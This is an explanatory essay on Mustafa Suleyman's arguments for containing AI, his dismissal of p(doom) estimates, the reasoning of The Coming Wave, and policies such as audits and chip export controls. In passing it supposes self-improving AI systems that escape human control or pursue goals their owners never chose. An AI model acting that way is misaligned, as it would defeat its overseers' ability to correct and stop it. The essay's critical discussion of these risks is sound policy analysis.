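# Mustafa Suleyman on containing AI and on the probability of doom

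## Who is Mustafa Suleyman, and what seems inconsistent in his position?

Mustafa Suleyman (born 1984) is a British entrepreneur and the chief executive of Microsoft AI, the part of Microsoft that develops the company's own artificial intelligence models. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, he argued that societies must find ways to contain powerful new technologies, especially AI and synthetic biology. Since November 2025 he has run a Microsoft program aimed at "humanist superintelligence", his name for very capable AI that has limited autonomy, tends to specialize in one domain and stays subordinate to people. He also rejects talk of "doom". In September 2026, when a researcher at a rival company put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at more than one in ten, Suleyman dismissed the estimate as an unhelpful way to frame the matter. That dismissal seems inconsistent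 with his own warnings about the need to contain AI.

Suleyman grew up in north London, the son of a Syrian taxi driver and an English nurse, and dropped out of Oxford at 19. He helped set up a telephone counselling service for young Muslims, worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London and then became a consultant in conflict resolution. In 2010 he founded the AI company DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. Google bought it in 2014, and Suleyman ran DeepMind's applied work, which included projects with British hospitals and a system that cut the energy used to cool Google's data centers by up to 40%. DeepMind put him on leave in August 2019 after allegations that he had bullied employees. He moved to a policy job at Google and left in January 2022. That year he started Inflection AI with the investor Reid Hoffman and the researcher Karén Simonyan, and in 2023 the company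 released a chatbot named Pi. Microsoft hired him, Simonyan and several of their colleagues in March 2024.

His job at Microsoft has changed twice. Chief executive Satya Nadella hired him to lead a new organization, Microsoft AI, which was in charge of the Copilot assistant, the Bing search engine and the Edge browser (*Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*, 2024). This was mostly a job in consumer products, and Nadella stressed that Microsoft would keep building on the models of its partner OpenAI. In November 2025, after Microsoft had renegotiated its deal with OpenAI, Suleyman also took on a new superintelligence team, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025). In March 2026, *Announcing Copilot leadership update* (Nadella and Suleyman, 2026) announced that Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive, would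 take over Copilot and report to Nadella, while Suleyman would keep his title and focus entirely on superintelligence and the company's own models.

The change did narrow his role, as GeekWire described, but it also moved him closer to the thing he warns about. In the same message, he called creating superintelligence his "overriding mission" at Microsoft. He still held the post on December 7, 2026, when he told a *Fortune* conference that safety, alignment and containment were "the only thing that matters" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'*).

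### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human performance across most or all intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds it. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, the essay that launched his program, Suleyman (2025) defines superintelligence in about the same way, but he also expects it to have an open-ended capacity for "learning to learn", so that it would probably keep improving after surpassing its makers. Most of his worry comes from this continued improvement. A chess program that beats every human player worries nobody, because it never learns to do anything else. But if a system keeps getting better at everything, a safety test it passed in January may be worth little by June. According to MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026), Microsoft forecasts in its draft rules for its models that superintelligent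 systems will surpass people at most tasks in the next decade.

Suleyman also uses "superintelligence" for something much narrower. He writes of a coming "medical superintelligence", and his example of progress toward it is MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system for diagnosis. By his account, it solved 85% of a set of notoriously hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, of which doctors solve at most about 20%. That is far beyond human performance, but only at one task, and the system does not improve itself without end. He says such specialized systems pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges". So he may mean one thing by "superintelligence" when he says he is building it and another when he says nobody knows how to control it.

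Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what people want or value. Suleyman describes it more plainly as making the system "care" (his quotation marks) enough about humans not to harm them.

Suleyman uses "containment" in two senses that differ enormously in scale. In *The Coming Wave*, it means a society's ability to monitor, limit, control and, if need be, shut down a technology wherever people use it. From 2025 on, he mostly applies the word to a single AI system, which its developer must secure and limit so that people keep control of it. Containment in the second sense can succeed while containment in the first fails, much as a high-security laboratory might keep a virus from leaking for thirty years while the recipe for making it spreads to every university with a gene synthesizer.

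Suleyman mixes the two senses at one point in the essay. He asks how anyone could contain a system that keeps getting smarter, which is a question about one machine. His answer returns to the book's problem, because he says that every commercial lab, start-up and government would have to do it, all the time, even before anyone deals with "the bad actors and the crazy garage tinkerers". The shift is understandable, since a perfectly secured system at Microsoft would be little comfort if somebody else ran an unsecured one.

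A doom probability, or p(doom), is a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It is a degree of belief, not a figure calculated from past extinctions. Two people's figures may also refer to different events (extinction, or a permanent loss of control), cover different periods, or rest on different assumptions about whether anyone builds a superintelligence. According to Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, the estimate that Suleyman dismissed came from Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI wipes out humanity above 10%.

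### The apparent inconsistency

A critic could make the case against Suleyman almost entirely from his own words. In the 2025 essay, he asks how people will contain, let alone align, a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are. He says he has met no developer, safety researcher or policy expert with "a reassuring answer". A system that keeps improving would also need to be contained and aligned "constantly, in perpetuity". He calls this the urgent challenge facing humanity in the 21st century.

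Suleyman also thinks there is little time. Lichtenberg reports that Suleyman forecast at the *Fortune* conference that models would outdo people at many if not most digital office tasks, probably in 2027 and "certainly by '28". He added that training runs with 1,000 times today's computation were already "baked into the system". A model that outperforms office workers is still some way short of a self-improving superintelligence, but it is a step towards one.

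Someone who believes all this seems committed to some probability of disaster, even if he never states it. If developers are heading toward a kind of system that could escape control, and nobody knows how to prevent that, the chance of disaster cannot be negligible. Thinking otherwise would require a reason, such as that nobody will build such a system, that it will turn out harmless by itself, or that a method of control will arrive in time. Any of these would be a reassuring answer, and Suleyman says he has not found one. He therefore appears to have no grounds for dismissing Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" for much the same situation.

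Suleyman's own questions make the inconsistency worse. In the essay, he asks, "How certain are we that we won't lose control?" and wants to know who will make the assessment. He is asking for a probability. One minus that probability is the chance of losing control, which is close to what people mean by p(doom).

He also needs such an estimate to keep his promises. In December 2025 he pledged that Microsoft would not go on developing a system with "the potential to run away from us", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create 'Human Aligned' Super Intelligence* (2025). Almost any very capable system has some potential to do that, so somebody at Microsoft must decide how much is too much, which seems hard to do without at least a rough idea of the odds. A year later he was blunter, telling Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it", according to The News International's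 *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). Given the admission that nobody has a reassuring answer about alignment, this rule would seem to forbid his overriding mission, at least until somebody finds one.

In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman coined the term "pessimism aversion" for the habit of looking away from dark possibilities because they are frightening. A hostile reader will make the harshest version of the charge, that he has since developed this habit himself.

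### Declining a number, judging the risk low, objecting to the tone

All of this assumes that Suleyman was expressing a view about the size of the risk when he dismissed Hubinger's estimate, and he may not have been. A person who dismisses a p(doom) might be declining to give a number because he thinks that nobody can know it or that it doesn't help anyone make decisions. He might believe that the risk is low. Or he might think that people are arguing about it with too much fear or too much certainty.

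A person can easily hold one of these attitudes without the others. A doctor can refuse to say how many months a patient has left without expecting a recovery. An actuary who puts the odds of a disaster at one in a thousand thinks the risk is low but is willing to give a number. Someone who privately thinks extinction is more likely than not can still dislike it when an ally shouts about it on television.

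Only the belief that the risk is low would flatly contradict the warnings in the essay. "Nobody knows how to control this" is consistent with "nobody can say how likely a disaster is", and both might stem from the same ignorance. A complaint about tone is also compatible with the warnings, but it is a little odd coming from Suleyman, who said in November 2025 that to accelerate at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission" (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*).

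In the September 2026 interview, Suleyman called Hubinger's estimate "not really a helpful frame". "Dismissed" is Herrera's word. As quoted, Suleyman objected to the framing; he did not call 10% too high or offer another figure. He said in the same interview that people were "genuinely concerned about the pace of progress" and that "we don't want to create something that we can't control", which is not how people usually talk about a danger they think is small. He was most likely declining to discuss the risk in numbers, but the evidence is thin, because someone who thought the true figure was one in a million could have used the same phrase.

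In the 2025 essay, he makes a different point when he rejects "binaries of boom and doom". He is objecting to a debate that offers only two outcomes, and the criticism applies to optimists as much as pessimists. It doesn't apply to estimates of p(doom), because someone who says "10%" has already rejected the binary by leaving 90% for all other outcomes. Quoting both remarks as a single rejection of doom confuses an objection to the tone of a debate with a reluctance to use numbers.

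In the essay, Suleyman comes closest to calling a risk low when he describes his own program as a way to get the benefits of the science without the "uncontrollable risks" part. That claim is about what Microsoft intends to build, but a p(doom) covers everyone's systems, and he writes in the same essay that less safe kinds of superintelligence may be able to develop faster and operate more freely. So even if he is right about Microsoft, the world could still be in serious danger.

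### The main texts

- **September 2023:** *The Coming Wave*, by Suleyman with Michael Bhaskar. It sets out the case for containing technologies and introduces the term "pessimism aversion".
- **November 6, 2025:** *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman's essay announcing the program and the team he leads. The remarks about "a reassuring answer" and "boom and doom" both come from it.
- **September 14, 2026:** Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a 37-page draft that Microsoft means to use in developing its models from 2027 on, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. *Fortune* published the interview with the "helpful frame" remark on the same day.

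## Why does "The Coming Wave" say that technology must be contained?

Suleyman wrote his book about containment before he joined Microsoft, while he was running Inflection AI. Its first chapter has the title "Containment Is Not Possible" and its thirteenth "Containment Must Be Possible". Most of what comes between is about how technologies spread and why governments struggle to keep up with them. Machines that escape human control get only a small part. Suleyman and Bhaskar, in *The Coming Wave*, argue roughly as follows:

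1. General-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine and electricity, get cheaper and spread almost everywhere, and people who try to stop them nearly always fail.
2. AI and synthetic biology (the design and engineering of organisms) are harder to control than earlier technologies, because they give small groups great power, improve very fast, have many uses and increasingly act without human direction.
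3. Rivalry between states, profit, open research and ego will keep people developing them whatever the risks.
4. Only nation states could contain these technologies, and nation states are already fragile and will weaken further under the shocks.
5. So, as the world stands, nobody will contain them.
6. If they spread without control, they may cause a catastrophe. Total control would take a surveillance state, and giving them up would bring stagnation and perhaps collapse.
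7. Therefore people must find a way to contain them that avoids all of these outcomes.

The last step of the argument is odd because Suleyman concludes that somebody must contain these technologies after spending most of the book arguing that containment is impossible.

### The historical record

Suleyman uses many historical cases to argue that technologies spread. He and Bhaskar cite a study that found only 24 general-purpose technologies in all of human history, and they count seven in the last hundred years. Each time, demand attracts manufacturers, the price falls, and the lower price creates more demand. Carl Benz had sold 69 cars by 1893. Henry Ford's assembly line later made cars cheap, and the world now has about 2 billion combustion engines.

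Once an invention has spread, its inventor no longer controls how people use it. Suleyman recalls that Thomas Edison built the phonograph to record people's thoughts and to help the blind, and was horrified that most people just wanted music. Refrigerator makers never meant to damage the ozone layer. Suleyman calls this combination of wide spread and unforeseen effects "the containment problem."

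In the book's third chapter, Suleyman describes past attempts to refuse new technologies. The Ottoman Empire held back the printing press, guilds smashed industrial machines, Japan isolated itself, and China rejected Western technologies. All of these attempts eventually failed. Suleyman thinks demand overwhelmed the resistance.

Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, point out that the Ottomans waited almost three centuries to permit printing in Ottoman Turkish, while they adopted new military technology quickly. So the state managed to hold back one technology while adopting others it wanted. Few people would call it a failure if somebody kept engineered pathogens out of circulation for that long. But the Ottomans only had to control their own territory, because a book printed in Venice did little harm in Istanbul. Controlling one territory wouldn't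 be enough for pathogens, since one released in Venice would soon reach Istanbul.

Nuclear weapons are Suleyman's partial exception, since only nine countries have them. He and Bhaskar credit a deliberate policy of nonproliferation by the nuclear powers, and say the weapons are also extremely complex and expensive. The policy took a lot of work. *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability* (2024) lists test bans, prohibitions on nuclear weapons in orbit, in Antarctica and on the seabed, and then the arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. The exception is only partial because the nine countries could still do terrible damage with the weapons they have.

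Suleyman finds a few other "glimmers of containment", including the moratoriums on biological and chemical weapons and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out ozone-destroying chemicals. He gives them little weight because each covers a very specific technology, and none stopped a general-purpose one.

The failures, though, were mostly one government or guild acting alone against something its neighbors were free to use, while the successes were agreements among many states. There seems to be no case in which many states tried together to restrain a general-purpose technology and failed. So history offers a good deal of evidence against unilateral bans but very little about the kind of containment Suleyman wants. He could fairly answer that nobody tried because nobody wanted to give up steam or electricity, and that AI will be no different. But that argument rests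 on people's incentives, and the list of past inventions adds little to it.

A reviewer for Air University, the US Air Force's center for professional military education, complained that Suleyman undermines his own call to action by showing that past containment has largely failed. Suleyman in effect replies that the few successes offer some guidance for the future. His reply is stronger than he makes it, because of the difference between acting alone and acting together.

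Mitcham and Fuchs (2024), in *AI's Wave*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, say that professional historians of technology would find the book's wave metaphor simplistic. Suleyman denies believing in any built-in technological destiny, and his account of demand and falling prices does not depend on the metaphor. But he also writes that "technology's nature is to spread, no matter the barriers", which is hard to read as anything other than a claim about destiny.

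### Four features of AI and synthetic biology

Suleyman thinks AI and synthetic biology will be harder to contain than cars or printing presses because they have four features, which he and Bhaskar call asymmetry, hyper-evolution, omni-use and autonomy.

Asymmetry means that one person or a small group can have an effect far out of proportion to their resources. A machine that prints DNA costs a few tens of thousands of dollars and fits on a bench in a garage. Professional norms are a weak defense because they fail if even one person ignores them. A professor in China broke the ethical norms of his field by editing the genomes of twins, and other scientists reacted with shock only after the twins were born in 2018.

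Hyper-evolution is very fast improvement. Sequencing a human genome cost $1 billion in 2003 and less than $1,000 by 2022. The computation used to train the best AI models grew more than a billionfold in under ten years. Legislatures take years to pass a law, so a law written for one generation of models may take effect after the next has arrived.

Suleyman uses the term "omni-use" instead of "dual-use", the usual term for technologies with both civilian and military applications. In 2020 an AI system searched through 100 million molecules and found a new antibiotic, halicin. Somebody could use the same kind of search to look for poisons. A government that wants to forbid this has to do it without also stopping the search for antibiotics.

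Autonomous systems act with less and less human oversight, and people cannot always predict what they will do. Suleyman concedes that all technology is to some extent asymmetric and has many uses, but he regards autonomy as new. Autonomy is a bigger problem for his argument than he admits. He writes that controlling a technology ultimately means controlling the people and societies behind it, which is true of a rifle or a uranium centrifuge but not of a machine that pursues goals its owner never chose.

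Suleyman thinks AI's concentration of power is temporary. AI may seem a poor example of asymmetry, because only a few rich companies can afford the computing power that the most capable models need. But in the week the book came out, he told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that offers career advice and runs a podcast about global risks, that smaller models were catching up with older large ones. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and three years later, he said, people were getting similar abilities from models with about 2 billion. He expected models that anyone can download to stay two to three years behind the best ones. If he is right, a great many people will before long be able to do what only a few companies can do today.

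### Incentives and fragile states

China has a national strategy to lead the world in AI by 2030. Suleyman and Bhaskar write that people called AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing Go, China's "Sputnik moment". Researchers want to publish, and DeepMind learned early that it had to let them if it wanted to hire the best. Companies want profit, and scientists want status and a legacy. Suleyman writes that a government could in theory restrain the research, the business and the egos, but it can't make its rivals stop competing.

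The reviewer for Diplomatic Courier concluded that political inertia and geopolitics may well defeat the containment Suleyman advocates. Suleyman hardly disagrees. He writes that there is no path to safety "without working with your adversaries", but this leaves open how governments would bring themselves to cooperate.

Suleyman was also adding to the incentives he described. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin asked whether he was speeding up the race, since the book calls for slowing down yet Inflection was building one of the world's largest supercomputers. Suleyman answered that training a larger chatbot was not dangerous in itself, that the models would get built whether or not he took part, and that taking part gave him a place at the White House when companies agreed on voluntary safety commitments. The first point was reasonable in 2023. The second is a problem because every other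 lab can say the same thing just as fairly, and if they all do, the race they call unstoppable consists largely of people who justify taking part this way.

Suleyman describes a "grand bargain" in which citizens accept the state's monopoly on force, and in return the state keeps order and provides public services. He and Bhaskar believe that inequality, distrust and populism have already weakened this bargain, and that new technologies will add shocks, which they call "fragility amplifiers": cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass misinformation, mass unemployment and accidents. One such accident happened in 2007, when a leaking pipe at Britain's Pirbright Institute, a high-security laboratory site, caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease that cost £147 million. As the shocks accumulate, Suleyman expects some democracies to decay into "zombie" governments and other states to become more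 controlling than any in history. He thinks neither kind could contain the technologies.

This part of the argument has the weakest evidence. Some states may well crumble while others tighten their control, but a forecast that covers both outcomes is hard to get wrong. *Book review*, posted on the forum LessWrong, also doubts one of the shocks Suleyman warns of, a collapse in jobs that would wipe out tax revenue just as people need welfare most. It argues that many governments coped with sudden job losses at the start of the COVID pandemic, at least for a year, and that an AI workforce would create plenty of wealth to tax. Suleyman partly agrees, since he proposes taxing capital more and labor less, but this assumes a state strong enough to collect the money.

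### Catastrophe, tyranny or stagnation

If these premises are right, we will have to choose among bad outcomes. If the technologies are open to everyone, somebody will eventually use them to start a pandemic or cripple a country's infrastructure. Fear of such attacks pushes governments toward total surveillance. Suleyman and Bhaskar describe a spiral in which each smaller failure brings demands for more control, and each increase in control weakens the checks on it, until a large enough disaster makes dictatorship feel like a relief. The equipment for surveillance already exists. The world has a billion surveillance cameras, about half of them in China.

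Suleyman argues that refusing the technologies would not solve the problem either. He says populations will shrink and age, demand for minerals such as lithium will soar, and avoiding decline would probably require productivity to double or triple. He calls the predicament "the dilemma", with catastrophe and dystopia as its two extremes, and says stagnation might make it a "trilemma". He calls the route between the extremes the "narrow path", and expects it to get narrower as the technologies become cheaper and more powerful.

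Stagnation is the least convincing of the three. Suleyman's case for the dangers of standing still is about giving up new technology in general, which is a much larger sacrifice than giving up the most advanced AI. Technology can improve a great deal without such AI. By his own figures, the price of solar power fell from $4.88 per watt in 2000 to 38 cents in 2019, before anyone had a very capable language model. He may be right that curing diseases or replacing retired workers will need AI of a kind that is also dangerous, but he would have to show this for each need.

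In the first chapter, Suleyman and Bhaskar call the worst outcomes "tail risks", meaning improbable events with extreme consequences. They say that the likelihood of each "may be small", but that even a slim chance requires urgent attention. Small risks can also add up to a large one. For example, if there were ten independent dangers with a 2% chance each, there would be an 18% chance that at least one of them happens. These figures are only an illustration, and Suleyman gives none.

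Scott Shapiro, a law professor who reviewed the book for the *Guardian*, was unpersuaded by the tail risks. He wrote that a climate emergency is happening now and that containing carbon is the defining challenge of the era. He found Suleyman conveniently optimistic about that challenge, and jokingly asked why AI can't solve containment too if it is going to solve climate change. The question has a serious point, but Suleyman thinks dealing with climate change requires new technology, not that technology alone will fix it. Containment is even less suitable to hand over to AI, because people would have to trust a system's advice about how to control systems like it. Rival governments would also still need to adopt the plan, even if it were perfect.

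### From "not possible" to "must be possible"

Suleyman and Bhaskar end the first chapter by saying that containment looks impossible and yet, "for all our sakes, containment must be possible". This is plainly a bad inference. A man adrift in the Atlantic needs fresh water, but that doesn't mean there is any on the boat. Insisting that we have a duty to contain technology doesn't show that we can, either. Philosophers commonly hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do, so if containment is impossible, nobody has a duty to achieve it.

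Suleyman's "must" is better read as a demand to create the conditions under which containment becomes possible, which is the purpose of his ten proposals. In the thirteenth chapter, he and Bhaskar write that containing the coming wave is "not possible in our current world", which leaves open the possibility that it could be contained later. Similarly, no institution in 1900 could have eradicated smallpox, but by 1980 people had built one that did. However, this reading requires obstacles that people can remove, and he often describes them as permanent. If technology always spreads no matter the barriers, no future world will contain it either, so his argument requires the weaker claim that it almost always does.

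The demand also makes sense as a bet. Suppose an attempt at containment has a probability *p* of working, success brings a benefit *G*, and failure does harm *C*. Trying is worthwhile if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. When *G* is the prevention of a global catastrophe, even a very small *p* is enough if failure does little harm. But Suleyman has explained that failure might do serious harm, because it could leave people with both a surveillance state and the dangerous technology. So the bet is probably good for modest measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, and much more doubtful for drastic ones.

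Some of the paradox comes from the word "containment". Suleyman and Bhaskar sometimes mean stopping a technology from spreading, but they also compare containment to guardrails, and count a technology as contained when people know the ways it can fail and manage them. By the guardrail standard, people have contained civil aviation, even though airliners fly everywhere, and Suleyman mentions that fewer planes crash than before. But then history isn't the nearly unbroken series of failures that he needs to support his claim that containment is "not possible". If containment means stopping the spread, history does show nearly unbroken failure, and it is hard to see why the next attempt should go better.

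He has grounds for thinking aviation is a misleading comparison. Regulators made flying safe by studying crashes for decades. They could learn this way because a crash kills hundreds of people, not millions. With an engineered virus, the first accident might be the worst. For uses like that, managing a technology's failures may mean keeping most people from having it at all.

In *Book review*, the LessWrong reviewer similarly complains that he can only guess at what Suleyman means by containment, and that the book gives many reasons why it is hard but little detail on which rules anyone could enforce. The first complaint is a bit unfair, since the book's glossary defines the term, but the second is right. The reviewer also quotes Suleyman's candid admission that there is "compelling evidence" against containment and that "temperamentally I remain an optimist". Some of the confidence behind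 "must" therefore comes from Suleyman's character and not from the evidence.

### Pessimism aversion

Suleyman explains the general lack of alarm with two stories from his own career. In the first, he warned a group of about a dozen technology founders and executives that AI might invade privacy, arm hackers and put many people out of work. His last slide showed the townspeople of *The Simpsons* with clubs and torches, and he told the room that "the pitchforks are coming", but he got blank stares. In the second, shortly before the COVID pandemic, a professor at a university seminar said that a single person probably already "has the capacity to kill a billion people" by making a new pathogen. The audience squirmed and said that there must be safeguards, and afterwards everyone, including Suleyman, went out for pizza.

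This is what he means by pessimism aversion, which he and Bhaskar think is strongest among elites. It extends beyond technology's enthusiasts, since many of the people he accuses of it agree with the critics and then do nothing. He even applies the term to people who want new laws and point out that governments have managed cars, planes and medicines. Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman's The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI* quotes him calling their response "the classic pessimism-averse answer".

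This is a believable description of a room full of executives, but a weak reply to sceptics, because people can believe something true out of cowardice. The seminar audience said that such diseases were surely difficult to make and that somebody could lock down the databases and secure the hardware. A biologist could check those claims, but Suleyman reports them as symptoms. He treats the objection that history is full of false prophets of doom in much the same way. His four features answer that objection far better, because they are reasons to think that this time might be different.

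Mitcham and Fuchs wonder whether Suleyman suffers from pessimism aversion himself. Their main example is his call for an "Apollo program" on AI safety. They argue that landing on the moon was a daunting engineering job with a clear finish, while AI safety is a "wicked problem", one where people can't even agree on what would count as a solution. In Suleyman's defense, he admits that nobody has the answers yet and that he was stuck in the pessimism aversion trap for too long. He told 80,000 Hours that he is neither an optimist nor a pessimist and is "just observing the facts as I see them", though in the book he calls himself an optimist by default.

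### Misuse before superintelligence

Little of "The Coming Wave" concerns superintelligence. Suleyman and Bhaskar write that AGI-like technologies, if they arrive, would pose containment problems beyond anything people have faced, and that humanity might lose its place at the top of the food chain. But they treat the "intelligence explosion", in which an AI repeatedly improves itself, mainly as a preoccupation of the tech elite. They prefer to discuss "artificial capable intelligence", their term for systems that can carry out complex goals with little oversight but are still well short of superintelligence. In most of their scenarios, the danger comes first from people, such as a terrorist with a DNA printer, a careless laboratory or a government that surveils its citizens too much.

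In the 80,000 Hours interview, Suleyman said that misuse by people was the near-term danger and that systems running out of control were perhaps ten years away. He said the main threat to the nation state was "the proliferation of power". He called the obsession with superintelligence a "seismic distraction", because officials who heard about it decided that the subject was too speculative. Confino (2023), in *AI's existential threat is a 'completely bonkers distraction'*, quoted him the same month as saying that there were "like 101 more practical issues" to talk about.

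Wiblin asked whether ten years wasn't rather soon. Suleyman apologized for seeming to trivialize the matter and said he had been talking about tactics for discussing it in public. He called misalignment "a super critical issue" that needed ten times as many people working on it. He had already given "a nontrivial percentage" to some kind of existential threat within a decade. So in 2023 he did not think the danger was negligible, but he disliked talk of superintelligence, partly because he thought it premature and partly because it put off the officials he wanted to persuade.

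Suleyman's case for containment did not depend on AI turning on humanity. Someone certain that this will never happen could still accept the book's whole argument, because engineered pandemics and failing states would be reason enough. So in 2023 he could call for containment and dismiss the existential threat from AI without contradicting himself. That is harder to do when AI itself is the main worry, as it became in his 2025 essay. Suleyman told Wiblin that Inflection was not trying to build a superintelligence and that he would step back from self-improvement and autonomy when the time came, but two years later he was leading Microsoft's superintelligence team.

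## How did the book propose to contain technology, and what has come of it?

Suleyman and Bhaskar call the last chapter of *The Coming Wave* "Ten Steps Toward Containment". They ask the reader to picture the steps as circles around a center. A few engineers work on the innermost one, and each circle outward brings in more people, until the steps involve the whole public. In the book's order, they are:

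1. Technical safety. Governments and companies would pay for an "Apollo program" of safety research, and the law would make companies spend a minimum share of their research budgets on it. Developers would test advanced systems before release and build in an off switch. This step deals with autonomy, since no law can restrain a machine that engineers can't stop.
2. Audits. Outsiders would get access to AI systems and attack them to find their flaws, a practice called red teaming. Otherwise a government has to take a company's word for what its models can do.
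3. Choke points. A few companies dominate parts of the supply chain, including Nvidia in AI chips, TSMC in manufacturing them and ASML in the machines that TSMC needs. Governments could slow development there, which would buy time for regulators and for defensive technologies.
4. Makers. Critics would help to build the technology instead of commenting from outside, and developers would bear the main responsibility for showing that it is safe. People who look for unforeseen harms would then be present while the design can still change.
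5. Businesses. Companies would adopt legal structures that tie profit to a social purpose, to weaken the profit motive behind the race.
6. Government. States would build technology themselves, hire people who understand it, keep records of the harm it does, license the most capable systems and tax capital more. This would repair some of the weakness that makes states poor at containing anything.
7. Alliances. Countries would sign something like the nuclear treaties and create an international regulator, the AI Audit Authority. This addresses rivalry between states.
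8. Culture. Researchers and companies would admit their failures quickly, so that others don't have to repeat them.
9. Movements. Citizens would put pressure on everyone else, because politicians and executives have little reason to take the other steps if nobody demands them.
10. Coherence. The other nine would have to reinforce one another, since a measure that works alone can still undo the one next to it.

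Suleyman knew from experience how hard the fifth step is. He told 80,000 Hours that DeepMind had made an ethics and safety board a condition of its sale to Google, and had later tried to become a "global interest company" with a legal duty to consider all its stakeholders. Google also set up a nine-member outside ethics board. Critics objected to one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Several members left, and the board collapsed within about a week. Alphabet, Google's parent company, then grew nervous about the global interest company. Suleyman blames the critics' intolerance. But the outside board had no legal power to block a technology and saw only what the company chose to show it, so it would probably not have restrained Google much even if everyone had stayed.

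Mitcham and Fuchs call the policy proposals the most "problematic" part of the book. Some are too broad to check; it is hard to see how anyone could tell whether coherence had been achieved, for example. But audits, choke points, regulation and alliances are specific enough to compare with what governments have done since 2023.

### Audits

Illinois has gone furthest. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026, as WGLT reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Edinger's *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026) reports that the act requires independent third parties to annually audit the safety practices behind frontier models. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that the audits begin in 2028 and that no other state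 had required them.

This is close to the book's second step, though weaker in one respect. *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Suleyman and the political scientist Ian Bremmer, argues that regulators need direct access to the core technology as well as a way to track its capabilities from a distance. An auditor of safety practices might find that a company followed all its procedures and still learn little about whether its model is dangerous, just as a financial auditor can approve the accounts of a business that is about to fail.

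The start date is also awkward, because the first compulsory audits would begin in the year by which Suleyman expects models to outperform office workers. Annual audits are infrequent for models that change every few months, although a company's safety practices presumably change less often than its models.

Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that academics would make poor auditors, because a young researcher with access to one company's secrets may well take a job at a competitor. He preferred the consultants whom companies already hire to break into their computer systems. They make their living by keeping secrets, and they can still say publicly whether a company met a standard. But a consultant who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the financial crisis of 2008.

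### Choke points

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, a year before the book came out. Suleyman described the controls to 80,000 Hours as "a declaration of economic war". He thought that the weaker chips China could still buy slowed its developers by 30% to 50%, and that they made up for this by buying 50% more chips, although that would offset a slowdown of only a third, and a 50% slowdown would take twice as many. He expected the controls to have a much larger effect with the next generation of chips, which China would not be able to buy at all.

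He didn't mention smuggling in that interview, but it has become the main worry. On December 3, 2026, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips reaching China and Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang told the senators he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls, according to Mollman (2026) in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) noted that he had never acknowledged the smuggling before. The committee also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he refuses to appear on December 17, Mollman and Feldman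 (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing*.

Huang's admission shows that chips are getting past the choke point, but not how many. The smuggling is also some evidence that the controls restrict supply, since smugglers would have no business if Chinese companies could legally buy all the chips they wanted. A few thousand smuggled chips would be an embarrassment, but a few hundred thousand would make the policy nearly useless. Mollman reports that lawmakers also worry about companies using restricted chips remotely. A Chinese company could do this through a data center abroad, without importing any chips.

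Bremmer and Suleyman saw in 2023 that governments could do little to stop a trained model from spreading, even with a perfect embargo on chips. Training a model takes an enormous number of chips, but running it takes far fewer. Meta's Llama-1 leaked onto the internet within days of its release. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute, downloadable models trail the best ones by only four to eight months. Suleyman had expected a gap of two to three years. If the report is right, a choke point gives governments much less time than he thought, unless companies also stop publishing their most capable models.

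Suleyman and Bhaskar accept this consequence. They write that limiting the spread of dangerous technology "means real censorship, possibly well beyond national borders" (quoted in P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment*). In the *Foreign Affairs* essay, Bremmer and Suleyman want an international body with the authority to take down an extremely dangerous model if someone uploads it. But taking down the original would not remove copies, and thousands of people might have made one by the time the body met.

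The export controls also have a different purpose from the book's choke points. Suleyman wanted to slow development so that regulators everywhere could catch up. The controls slow China while American companies build as fast as they can, so they mainly give the United States a lead. A country with a long lead could pause for safety work without falling behind, but the lead helps containment only if the country uses it for safety. Bremmer and Suleyman wrote that Washington and Beijing were both concentrating on going faster.

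### Government

Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) reported that Suleyman wanted governments to license powerful AI systems, so that developers would need permission before going ahead. He and Bremmer also argued that developers should have to prove a system safe above some reasonable threshold.

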